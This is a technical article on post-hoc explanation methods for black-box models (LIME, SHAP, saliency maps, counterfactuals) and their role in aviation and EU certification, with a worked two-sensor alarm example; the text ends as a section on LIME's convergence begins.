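# Post-hoc explanation of black-box models for certification

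## What a post-hoc explanation is and when it is used

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces without changing the model. The reason for a prediction comes after the prediction itself (Zia and Malik, 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*). Engineers use such explanations for black-box models, whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable model, one simple enough for people to understand directly, such as a short list of if-then rules.

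Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or an independent body, that a product meets stated requirements. If the product contains a model that makes decisions, the assessor wants evidence that the model does what it should and nothing else. Tests supply some of this evidence, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a model can pass them for a bad reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the X-ray equipment and has no medical content. An explanation that exposed this would be more useful to an assessor than another thousand correct diagnoses from the same hospital.

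Most models of this kind compute a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. For a loan model with two inputs, income and debt, the boundary is a curve on a chart, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. For a model that takes 10,000 pixels, it is a surface in 10,000 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Someone who knew the whole boundary, and which side was which, would know every decision the model could make, so the boundary is a good standard for judging how much an explanation reveals.

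Post-hoc explanations can be local, explaining one output, or global, explaining the model as a whole. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the partial dependence plot as a global example, which shows how the prediction varies with one feature across the entire dataset. Its local example is SHAP, which divides one patient's prediction among that patient's features. A local explanation that is correct for one case may not apply to another.

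Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. When the explanation is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original, researchers measure how well the imitation fits and call the result fidelity. A surrogate can fit well and still describe the model wrongly. Rudin's example is criminal justice, where most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in her American data, so a surrogate built on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the models don't use it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded from that model that COMPAS depended on race.

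### The four families and the access they need

A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box near one input; LIME is the best-known method. Feature attribution divides the model's output among its input features, giving each feature, such as income or debt, a number for its share. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the model decides differently. In Rudin's example, a refused applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in a network's internal activations (the numbers its hidden units produce) that separates examples of a human concept from other examples. An assessor can use CAVs to examine whether a network labeled a picture "cow" because of the animal's body or because of the grassland behind it, a question Shukla (2025) poses in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models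 through the lens of counterfactuals*.

The methods an assessor can use depend on how much access to the model the supplier gives. The least demanding methods require only queries, in which the assessor submits an input, records the score, changes the input and repeats. Others require gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) require the model's internal activations.

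| Method | Family | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local surrogate | Queries only |
| Kernel SHAP | Feature attribution | Queries only |
| Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients | Feature attribution | Gradients of the score with respect to the input |
| Counterfactual search | Counterfactual explanation | Queries only for some searches, gradients for others |
| TCAV (Testing with CAVs) | Concept activation vectors | Activations of a hidden layer, and gradients of the score with respect to them |

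Hatherley and colleagues call LIME model-agnostic because it runs on any model, and saliency maps model-specific because they work only on neural networks and other gradient-based models. A saliency map of a random forest, for example, would be blank. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its score changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

An assessor who can only query a model can estimate its gradient by changing each input slightly in turn, but the number of queries grows with the number of inputs. A single gradient for a 100-by-100-pixel image takes about 10,000 queries. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that their method, Integrated Gradients, can operate with 20 to 300 calls to the network. Estimating the gradient for each of those calls through queries would take about 200,000 to 3 million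 queries per image.

A black-box model is opaque to people, but an assessor may still have access to its weights and be able to compute its gradients. Rudin applies the term both to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. COMPAS is proprietary but not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could interpret it if the owner published it. A deep network can be too complicated to comprehend even when all its weights are public. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) excludes proprietary systems and treats complexity as the main difficulty. Complexity is often the main difficulty in certification too, since an applicant can hand over the weights and the assessor will still be unable to follow the arithmetic.

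Access to the weights also does not remove training opacity, where experts cannot see how the training data led to the model's parameters. Hatherley and colleagues take this term from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who distinguishes it from inference opacity, where experts cannot see why an input leads to an output. The methods in the table address only inference opacity, so an assessor needs other methods to find out why training produced this model rather than another.

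### Whether to explain a black box or replace it

Rudin (2019) argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. One reason is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. Any explanation that still leaves a need for the black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader cannot tell in which cases.

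This objection works well against surrogates, which stand in for the model, but less well against counterfactuals. "With $1,000 less debt this applicant would have qualified" is a claim about a single point, and one query to the model can show whether it is true. Such an explanation can be faithful and still leave out nearly everything an assessor wants to know. Rudin also criticizes explanations for being incomplete, mostly saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output. She shows a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" and the map of evidence for "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

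Rudin also argues empirically, calling it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful features. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a short rule list that predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives. She explains such results by what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that fit a dataset about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. She offers this as a theory, and finding the readable model may still be hard. *Interpretable Machine Learning*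 (2021), a survey of the field, repeats the accuracy claim in general terms, stating that a black box is generally no more accurate than a well-designed interpretable model.

Designing an interpretable model well is difficult because such models are usually constrained, and constrained problems are harder to solve. Rudin concedes that building one takes computation and domain expertise that many organisations lack, but replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) therefore describes the trade-off as one between interpretability and specialist labour, though it notes that some physicists at the Large Hadron Collider also expect to lose performance. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those which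 optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train. In classification, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best on it, so a team has to try several. The study did not include black-box models, so it does not measure the size of any accuracy gap.

Interpretability is harder to define for images than for tables, because a rule about a handful of individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin's solution is a network that ends in a layer of prototypes. To classify a bird, it compares parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes from which her collaborators derived them. An assessor can read the final sum, but the layers that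 determine what counts as similar are still a deep network, so part of the assessor's problem remains.

Inherently interpretable models can also be impractical for audio, though people sometimes overstate the difficulty. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compares an interpretable and a black-box model for recognising emotion in music, using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations chosen to upset the output. The interpretable model was more robust than the black-box model, and it matched a model trained specifically to resist such attacks while using less computation. This result covers only one undemanding task, but it shows that interpretable models are not always impractical for audio.

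Advice on how to design a model comes too late for a company that has bought one. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a post-hoc explainer is the only kind that can still be added to a legacy or inaccessible system. Certification will often involve such components, and an integrator who has only a query interface can use only the methods in the query-only rows of the table.

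In a philosophical reply to Rudin, Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. They observe that human experts also give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with a model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they had saliency masks than when they had the black box alone. The masks made the radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This helps users judge individual cases, but an assessor has to approve the model for every case. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a spurious correlation, which is the sort of fault the assessor is looking for.

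Oh's defence fits certification better, although it is about scientific discovery. Oh argues that approximate explanations can give understanding if people validate them and treat them as a source of testable hypotheses. An assessor could likewise use an explanation to decide where to test, and then rely on the test results as evidence.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, took four types of black box trained on tabular data and rebuilt a predictor from each explanation by adding up the effects it assigned to the features. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, an interpretable additive model fitted directly to the data reached 0.900, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat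 against Rudin's position, since an explained black box keeps its extra accuracy and loses little in explanation, but they say the results do not settle the debate.

The same figures can also support Rudin's position. The additive model scores 0.900 and can be described exactly. By Selbæk and Hammer's own analysis, the black box's 0.017 advantage comes from interactions between features, which no additive explanation can convey. An assessor who approved the black box because of its SHAP values would therefore be approving the part that SHAP left out. Rudin would also object to the comparison itself, because in her work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the significant gains came when analysts could read a model, notice errors in the data and repair them.

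In certification, unlike in most hospital use, the party supplying the explanation wants a particular verdict. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) finds that local explanations of standard algorithms are highly ambiguous even on simple datasets, so a supplier who can choose the method and its settings can pick the most flattering explanation. The paper recommends simple models for adversarial contexts, but notes that nobody seems to have studied how they perform against a motivated adversary.

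Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would only require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. An applicant for certification could meet the weaker requirement today for tabular data, and an assessor would then at least know how much accuracy, if any, was gained by using a black box.

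### The two-sensor alarm

Checking an explanation of a real black box is awkward, because nobody has the true account to hold it against. A model small enough to read gets round this. The two-sensor alarm takes two readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has one hidden unit, which computes

h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

The score is f = 1 − h, and the alarm sounds when f ≥ 0.8.

The operation max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. When both readings are 0, h is 1 and the score is 0. As the readings rise, h falls by their sum until it reaches 0, where it stays. The score f is therefore the sum of the two readings, capped at 1. Readings of 0.3 and 0.3 give a score of 0.6 and no alarm, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.9 and an alarm. A reading of 0.8 on one sensor is enough to trigger the alarm even if the other reads 0. Sundararajan and colleagues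 use the one-sensor form of this network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as a test case for attribution methods.

The true decision boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.8. The alarm stays off for inputs below this line, which form a triangle covering 32% of the square of possible readings. The score stops rising at a second line, x₁ + x₂ = 1, which has no effect on any decision. Between the two lines, the alarm is on and the score is still rising. Above the second line, in half of the square, the score is flat.

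The case to explain is the input (1, 1), with both sensors at their maximum. For this input, h = max(0, −1) = 0, so f = 1 and the alarm sounds.

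## What certification rules ask of an explanation

Suppose an engineer wrote the two-sensor alarm by hand for use on an aircraft. The engineer would start from a requirement, such as "the alarm shall sound when the two readings add up to 0.8 or more." Under DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software normally follow, the engineer would refine this requirement into a design and the design into source code, recording how each part derives from the previous step. This record, called traceability, lets an assessor trace a requirement to the code that implements it, or a line of code to the requirement that justifies it.

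Testers then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the program may contain a function nobody asked for. For more critical software, someone other than the author must do much of this checking, and the certification authority reviews the records. The tests give evidence that the software does what it should, while traceability and coverage provide most of the evidence that it does nothing else.

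A trained version of the alarm would run almost the same program, but its weights would come from data, and no document would explain the value of the weight on x₂. If training set that weight to 0, the alarm would ignore the second sensor but still stay silent at (0, 0) and sound at (1, 1). These two tests would achieve complete coverage, since they run every line of the program and produce both decisions, yet they would miss the fault. Another test at (0, 0.9) would catch it here, but a model that takes 10,000 pixels as input has too many possible inputs to test them all.

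*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also places the break at the training process and the weights, which take over the role of source code but aren't specified in the requirements document. The paper also cites non-determinism as a cause, which is less convincing. A network with frozen weights normally returns the same score for the same input, just as the alarm does, but the assessor still lacks a reason for each weight.

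The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with learning assurance. EASA wanted to shift the assurance process towards the data and the learning, and saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on unseen operational data (Aviation Today, 2021). *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the resulting W-shaped process. Conventional development has a V shape, with requirements and design going down one side and verification coming up the other. The W adds steps for learning in the middle. Engineers collect and label data to match the requirements, choose metrics and candidate architectures, train a model, evaluate it on a separate test set, implement it on the target hardware and verify it again there. A final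 independent check covers whether the data met the requirements and whether the team used the data correctly.

Learning assurance also needs a substitute for the lost traceability. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft guidance, EASA uses the declared operating conditions as a "proxy". An assessor who cannot trace an output to a line somebody wrote can at least check that the input fell within the conditions the applicant declared. This check is weaker than traceability because a model can produce outputs for bad reasons within those conditions too.

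### EASA's nine objectives

EASA set out what it expects of explanations in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them and may act automatically under human oversight. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a model's inner design transparent enough, particularly for neural networks. Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 address this limitation.

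| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of these groups needs explained |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate its level of confidence in an output |
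| EXP-05 | Design it to monitor whether inputs stay within the declared operating conditions |
| EXP-06 | Design it to monitor whether outputs stay within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Design it to monitor whether confidence stays within the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after operation |

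EASA intends EXP-01 to cover at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Under EXP-02, it says explanations should support at least three goals: a stronger link between input and output, the detection of residual bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours. It sets no test for whether an explanation has achieved any of them.

Strengthening the input-output link would restore some of the traceability lost in training. For the two-sensor alarm, a useful explanation would show whether both readings raise the score, and so would expose the faulty version that ignores x₂. Individual weights would still have no corresponding requirements, but an assessor would have some reason to believe that the model responds to the right inputs.

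Residual bias is skew that remains after the earlier checks on the data and the training. EASA wants applicants to look for it in the trained model, the inference model or both. The inference model is the version that engineers have converted, and perhaps simplified for speed, to run on the operational hardware. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion, and explanations ought to meet the same standard. An attribution computed on the trained model before engineers rounded its weights describes a slightly different model from the one that flies, and an applicant would have to show that the difference doesn't matter.

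The most demanding goal is to show that a model has no unintended behaviours, because an assessor wants to know that it does what it is meant to do and nothing else. An explanation could reveal that an X-ray network relies on the word "portable", and a single finding of that kind might be enough to refuse approval. But if an engineer explains 500 outputs and notices nothing odd, the model may still behave badly on the next input. Local explanations can therefore refute the claim that a model has no unintended behaviours far more easily than they can support it.

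The concept paper also distinguishes explanations of the machine-learning item itself (global explanation) from explanations of one of its outputs (local explanation). EASA calls the first "a priori" and reserves "post hoc" for the second. This use of "post hoc" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers global methods such as partial dependence plots.

For EXP-03, EASA gives examples of methods for convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. At item level, these are visualisations of the network's filters, generative methods, and the inputs that activate parts of the network most strongly. At output level, they are local approximation (the idea behind LIME and other local surrogates), visualisation of activations, and saliency maps. EASA mentions neither counterfactual explanations nor concept activation vectors here, but this does not exclude them, because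 it calls the material illustrative and expects it to change with research. An applicant who wanted to use either method would have to argue from the needs identified under EXP-02.

EASA's concept paper uses "surrogate models" to mean learned models that replace computationally intensive physics simulations, such as models of aircraft performance, rather than local approximations like those LIME produces. For these models, two further objectives require the applicant to capture the accuracy and fidelity of the original simulation, so that the surrogate's accuracy can be verified against it, and to identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty the surrogate introduces. None of the nine EXP objectives sets a comparable requirement for a local approximation used as an explanation. The applicant has to document the explanation method, but EASA sets no minimum level of faithfulness.

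In a later paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a principle that could fill part of this gap. Under this principle, an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it can be trusted for its task, if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that reflects the risk. The same reasoning applies to explanation software, although EASA does not discuss it here. An assessor can check a counterfactual with a single query but cannot check a saliency map that way, and so would have more reason to ask for evidence about the program that produced the map.

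EASA also calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, because without confidence in a model's performance and intended behaviour, "AI explainability is impractical". An applicant therefore could not use persuasive explanations to make up for unrepresentative data or missing tests. EASA does expect explanation methods to support the objectives of learning assurance. It anticipates that engineers and investigators will need explanations at every AI level, and that the number of objectives that apply will depend mainly on the system's criticality.

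### Confidence, monitoring and recording

EXP-04 to EXP-09 cover what the system measures about itself while it runs and the records it keeps for people to examine. They do not require LIME, SHAP or saliency maps.

Under EXP-04, the confidence indication must be based on actual measurements or on a quantified level of uncertainty. EASA reasons under EXP-07 that an AI-based system's decisions may not always be fully reliable, so the system should compute its confidence and include it in explanations as needed. A confidence value doesn't explain why the model made a decision. The faulty alarm that ignores x₂ could report high confidence while a real danger showed up only on the second sensor.

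The input monitoring under EXP-05 covers the range of the inputs and their distribution. For the two-sensor alarm, a reading of 1.3 would be out of range. Distribution is harder to monitor because every pixel in a night-time photograph may have a permitted value, yet the image may look nothing like the daylight photographs in the training data. An alert in such a case would warn the operator that the certification evidence no longer covers the situation, but it would not explain the output.

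Recording under EXP-09 serves three purposes. Airlines and other operators use the data to check whether they are using the system safely, for example through the flight data monitoring programmes already required for some large aeroplanes. The applicant uses data from daily operation to find deviations from expected behaviour, such as inputs gradually drifting away from the conditions assumed in design. Accident investigators use recordings to reconstruct the sequence of events, and only this purpose requires a crash-protected recorder. For the two kinds of routine monitoring, EASA wants enough data to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation and to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

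These recordings could matter more to post-hoc explanation than EXP-03 does, because an investigator can't apply even a perfectly faithful method to a case without its inputs. An investigator who has the exact inputs and the same version of the model can run any of the field's methods on that case.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA treats explanation for end users separately, under the name operational explainability. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes EASA's division as explanations for developers, for end users during operation, and for governance and maintenance afterwards. Issue 02 groups development and post-operation together because both require a deeper look into the design. The air traffic study covers an operational case, a system that suggests safe and efficient routes and has an explanation layer so that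 human operators can interpret its advice.

A pilot or controller has to decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to act on one output. As mefby points out, a complete account of a deep network would be useless for that. The operational explanation should give the right information at the right level of detail and at the right moment. EASA notes that output-level explanations can be simpler, so people who are not machine-learning experts can understand them. It also allows applicants to reuse methods from EXP-03 to produce them. The saliency masks that helped radiologists decide when to overrule a model were output-level explanations.

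Explanations that help with individual cases do not show an assessor that the whole model is acceptable, and one that sounds too convincing can also mislead the operator. In its conference paper, EASA lists over-trust and under-trust among the problems AI can create for operators, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they have dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would like a stricter rule. It told the trade publication Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* also reports the association's view that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other system. Taken literally, this position would exclude most deep networks, even if explanations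 accompanied them. EASA is more permissive. In 2021 it described the aim of learning assurance as opening the black box "as much as practicable".

### What is binding in aviation

None of EASA's nine objectives is a legal requirement in itself, and EASA states in the foreword to Issue 02 of the concept paper that it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. However, EASA may refer to the material in a document for a particular certification project, such as a Certification Review Item, so an applicant who ignored the paper could still encounter its contents later in the process.

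EASA (2026) released a newer version, Proposed Issue 03, in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly represented knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. An absent operator cannot read an explanation, so Level 3 relies more on what engineers establish beforehand and what investigators can reconstruct afterwards. Issue 02 remains important because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, makes Issue 02 the basis for the new rules.

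EASA published the first product of that task, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Acceptable means of compliance are not binding in EASA's system, so an applicant may propose another way of meeting a rule but must show that it works. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. Comments eventually closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

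On explainability, EASA told Halldale that the proposal emphasises operational explanation, so that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The proposal also addresses unintended behaviour and requires traceable records for oversight and investigations. EASA would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not let a certified system keep learning in service. This last restriction helps anyone who relies on post-hoc explanations, because an explanation describes a model with particular weights and any change to them could make it outdated. If the weights change only through controlled updates, the applicant at least knows when to repeat the analysis.

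Industry is preparing a technical standard in parallel, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The aviation standards body EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. Its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. The standard is still a draft, and the page for *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible for it, lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases should follow by the end of June 2027. Until the standard is published and an authority recognises it, an applicant cannot use compliance with it as a settled route to approval.

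### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Car manufacturers face the same problem under different standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones. An explanation can help them find unknown scenarios. If a saliency map suggests that a pedestrian detector relies on shadows, engineers can test it at noon and under cloud. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, manufacturers build an assurance argument that includes evidence on data, testing and monitoring in use. An explanation could be part of the evidence. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them compulsory.

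The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, if a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Yourself*, add that the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation also uphold a right to an explanation of automated decisions with significant effects. A counterfactual could supply only part of the explanation Article 86 requires.

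The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's transparency duty in Article 13 will apply to aircraft manufacturers through aviation rules that the EU has yet to adopt. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The individual right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to the Act's own list of high-risk uses, so it does not entitle a passenger to an explanation of the flight controls.

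## Local surrogate models

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, and local surrogates rely on this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

### How LIME works

LIME explains one output in five steps:

1. Choose interpretable features, which need not be the model's own inputs. For a text they are the words in it. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each feature can be on (1) or off (0), and in the original input they are all on.
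2. Perturb the input by switching off a random selection of features, and repeat this many times. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a superpixel turns it grey.
3. Query the black box on every altered version and record the score.
4. Weight each altered version by its nearness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on a word means that, in this neighbourhood, the score tends to be higher when the word is present. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

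Formally, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box's score, and g comes from a family of readable models, in this case linear ones. The proximity kernel πₓ gives each altered version z the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A version identical to x has weight 1, and one at distance σ has weight 0.37. The loss L is the weighted squared error, the sum over all altered versions of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which features are on. A mistake near x therefore costs more than the same mistake far away.

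The complexity penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. For linear models, it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of this design. First, a black box may be so non-linear, even close to x, that no linear model approximates it well, though the error on the samples gives some warning of this. Second, the chosen features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, superpixels cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is spread over the whole image. An assessor should therefore ask which faults the chosen features could reveal. Superpixels could reveal that an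 X-ray network relies on the word "portable", because the word occupies a particular place in the image.

### Tests on people, including the husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on interpretable classifiers that used at most 10 words for any one product review. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these classifiers relied on.

They also explained a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations gave weight to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on new web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many such words reached 69.0% on the web pages but scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, so someone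 with only the original test results would have approved the model that did worse on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing the LIME explanations.

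| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is encouraging for an assessor who is looking for spurious cues, but the test was easy. The fault was severe and lay in a visible part of the picture, and the ten predictions included both of the mistakes that revealed it. The students had all taken a machine-learning course, and nearly half of them had thought of snow without help. No comparison group looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

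Nobody can read an explanation for every input, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, a procedure that selects a small set to inspect. It looks for inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition, adding at each step the input that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. SP-LIME can only choose from the inputs it receives, so it won't reveal a fault that none of them triggers.

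### The two-sensor alarm and the width of the kernel

For the two-sensor alarm at (1, 1), the natural interpretable features are the sensors themselves. Switching a sensor off sets its reading to the baseline, 0. This gives four possible inputs. The score is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With equal weights, the best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂,

with an R² of 0.67. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate reproduces.

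The surrogate correctly shows that both sensors raise the score and matter equally. It would also expose the faulty alarm that ignores x₂, because the same procedure gives that alarm coefficients of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

The surrogate describes the decision boundary poorly. It reaches 0.8 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.1, whereas the alarm's true boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0.8. At (0.5, 0.5) the alarm sounds, but the surrogate gives 0.75 and predicts silence. It makes the same error at (1, 0), one of the four points used to fit it. Over the square of possible readings, the surrogate is wrong for 27.5% of inputs, and every error is a missed alarm.

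Sampling closer to the input may not solve this problem. If every sample keeps both readings above 0.5, every score is 1, and the best fit is g = 1 with a coefficient of 0 on each sensor. This fit describes the neighbourhood accurately, since small changes to either reading make no difference there, but it is useless to an assessor because the coefficient on x₂ would also be 0 in the faulty alarm.

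Between these extremes, the answer depends on how quickly the kernel reduces the weights. Suppose (1, 1) has weight 1, an input with one sensor off has weight w, and (0, 0) has weight w².

| Weight w | Coefficient on each sensor | Surrogate's boundary | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | x₁ + x₂ = 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.72 | 0.42 | x₁ + x₂ = 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | x₁ + x₂ = 0.80 | 0.33 |
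| 0.11 | 0.10 | None: it predicts an alarm everywhere | 0.18 |

At w = 0.25 the surrogate has exactly the right boundary, but only by luck. Its coefficients are 0.2, while the alarm's score rises by 1 for each unit of either reading until it reaches the cap. The R² does not indicate the match either, since the surrogate with the correct boundary fits only half as well as the one that gets 27.5% of inputs wrong. Engineers still use local R² to judge LIME. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages it over all test cases to measure fidelity. A high average shows that the surrogates reproduce the sampled scores, but the decision boundary may run between the samples.

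An assessor can learn little from a LIME explanation without knowing its kernel width, baseline and sampling scheme. Since the applicant may choose all three, the assessor could ask for the explanation at several kernel widths and treat a coefficient that appears at every width as better supported than one that appears at only one.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME samples at random, but its coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. Two theoretical papers derive the limits for numerical tabular data. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a slightly simplified version of LIME, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extends the analysis to the default implementation.

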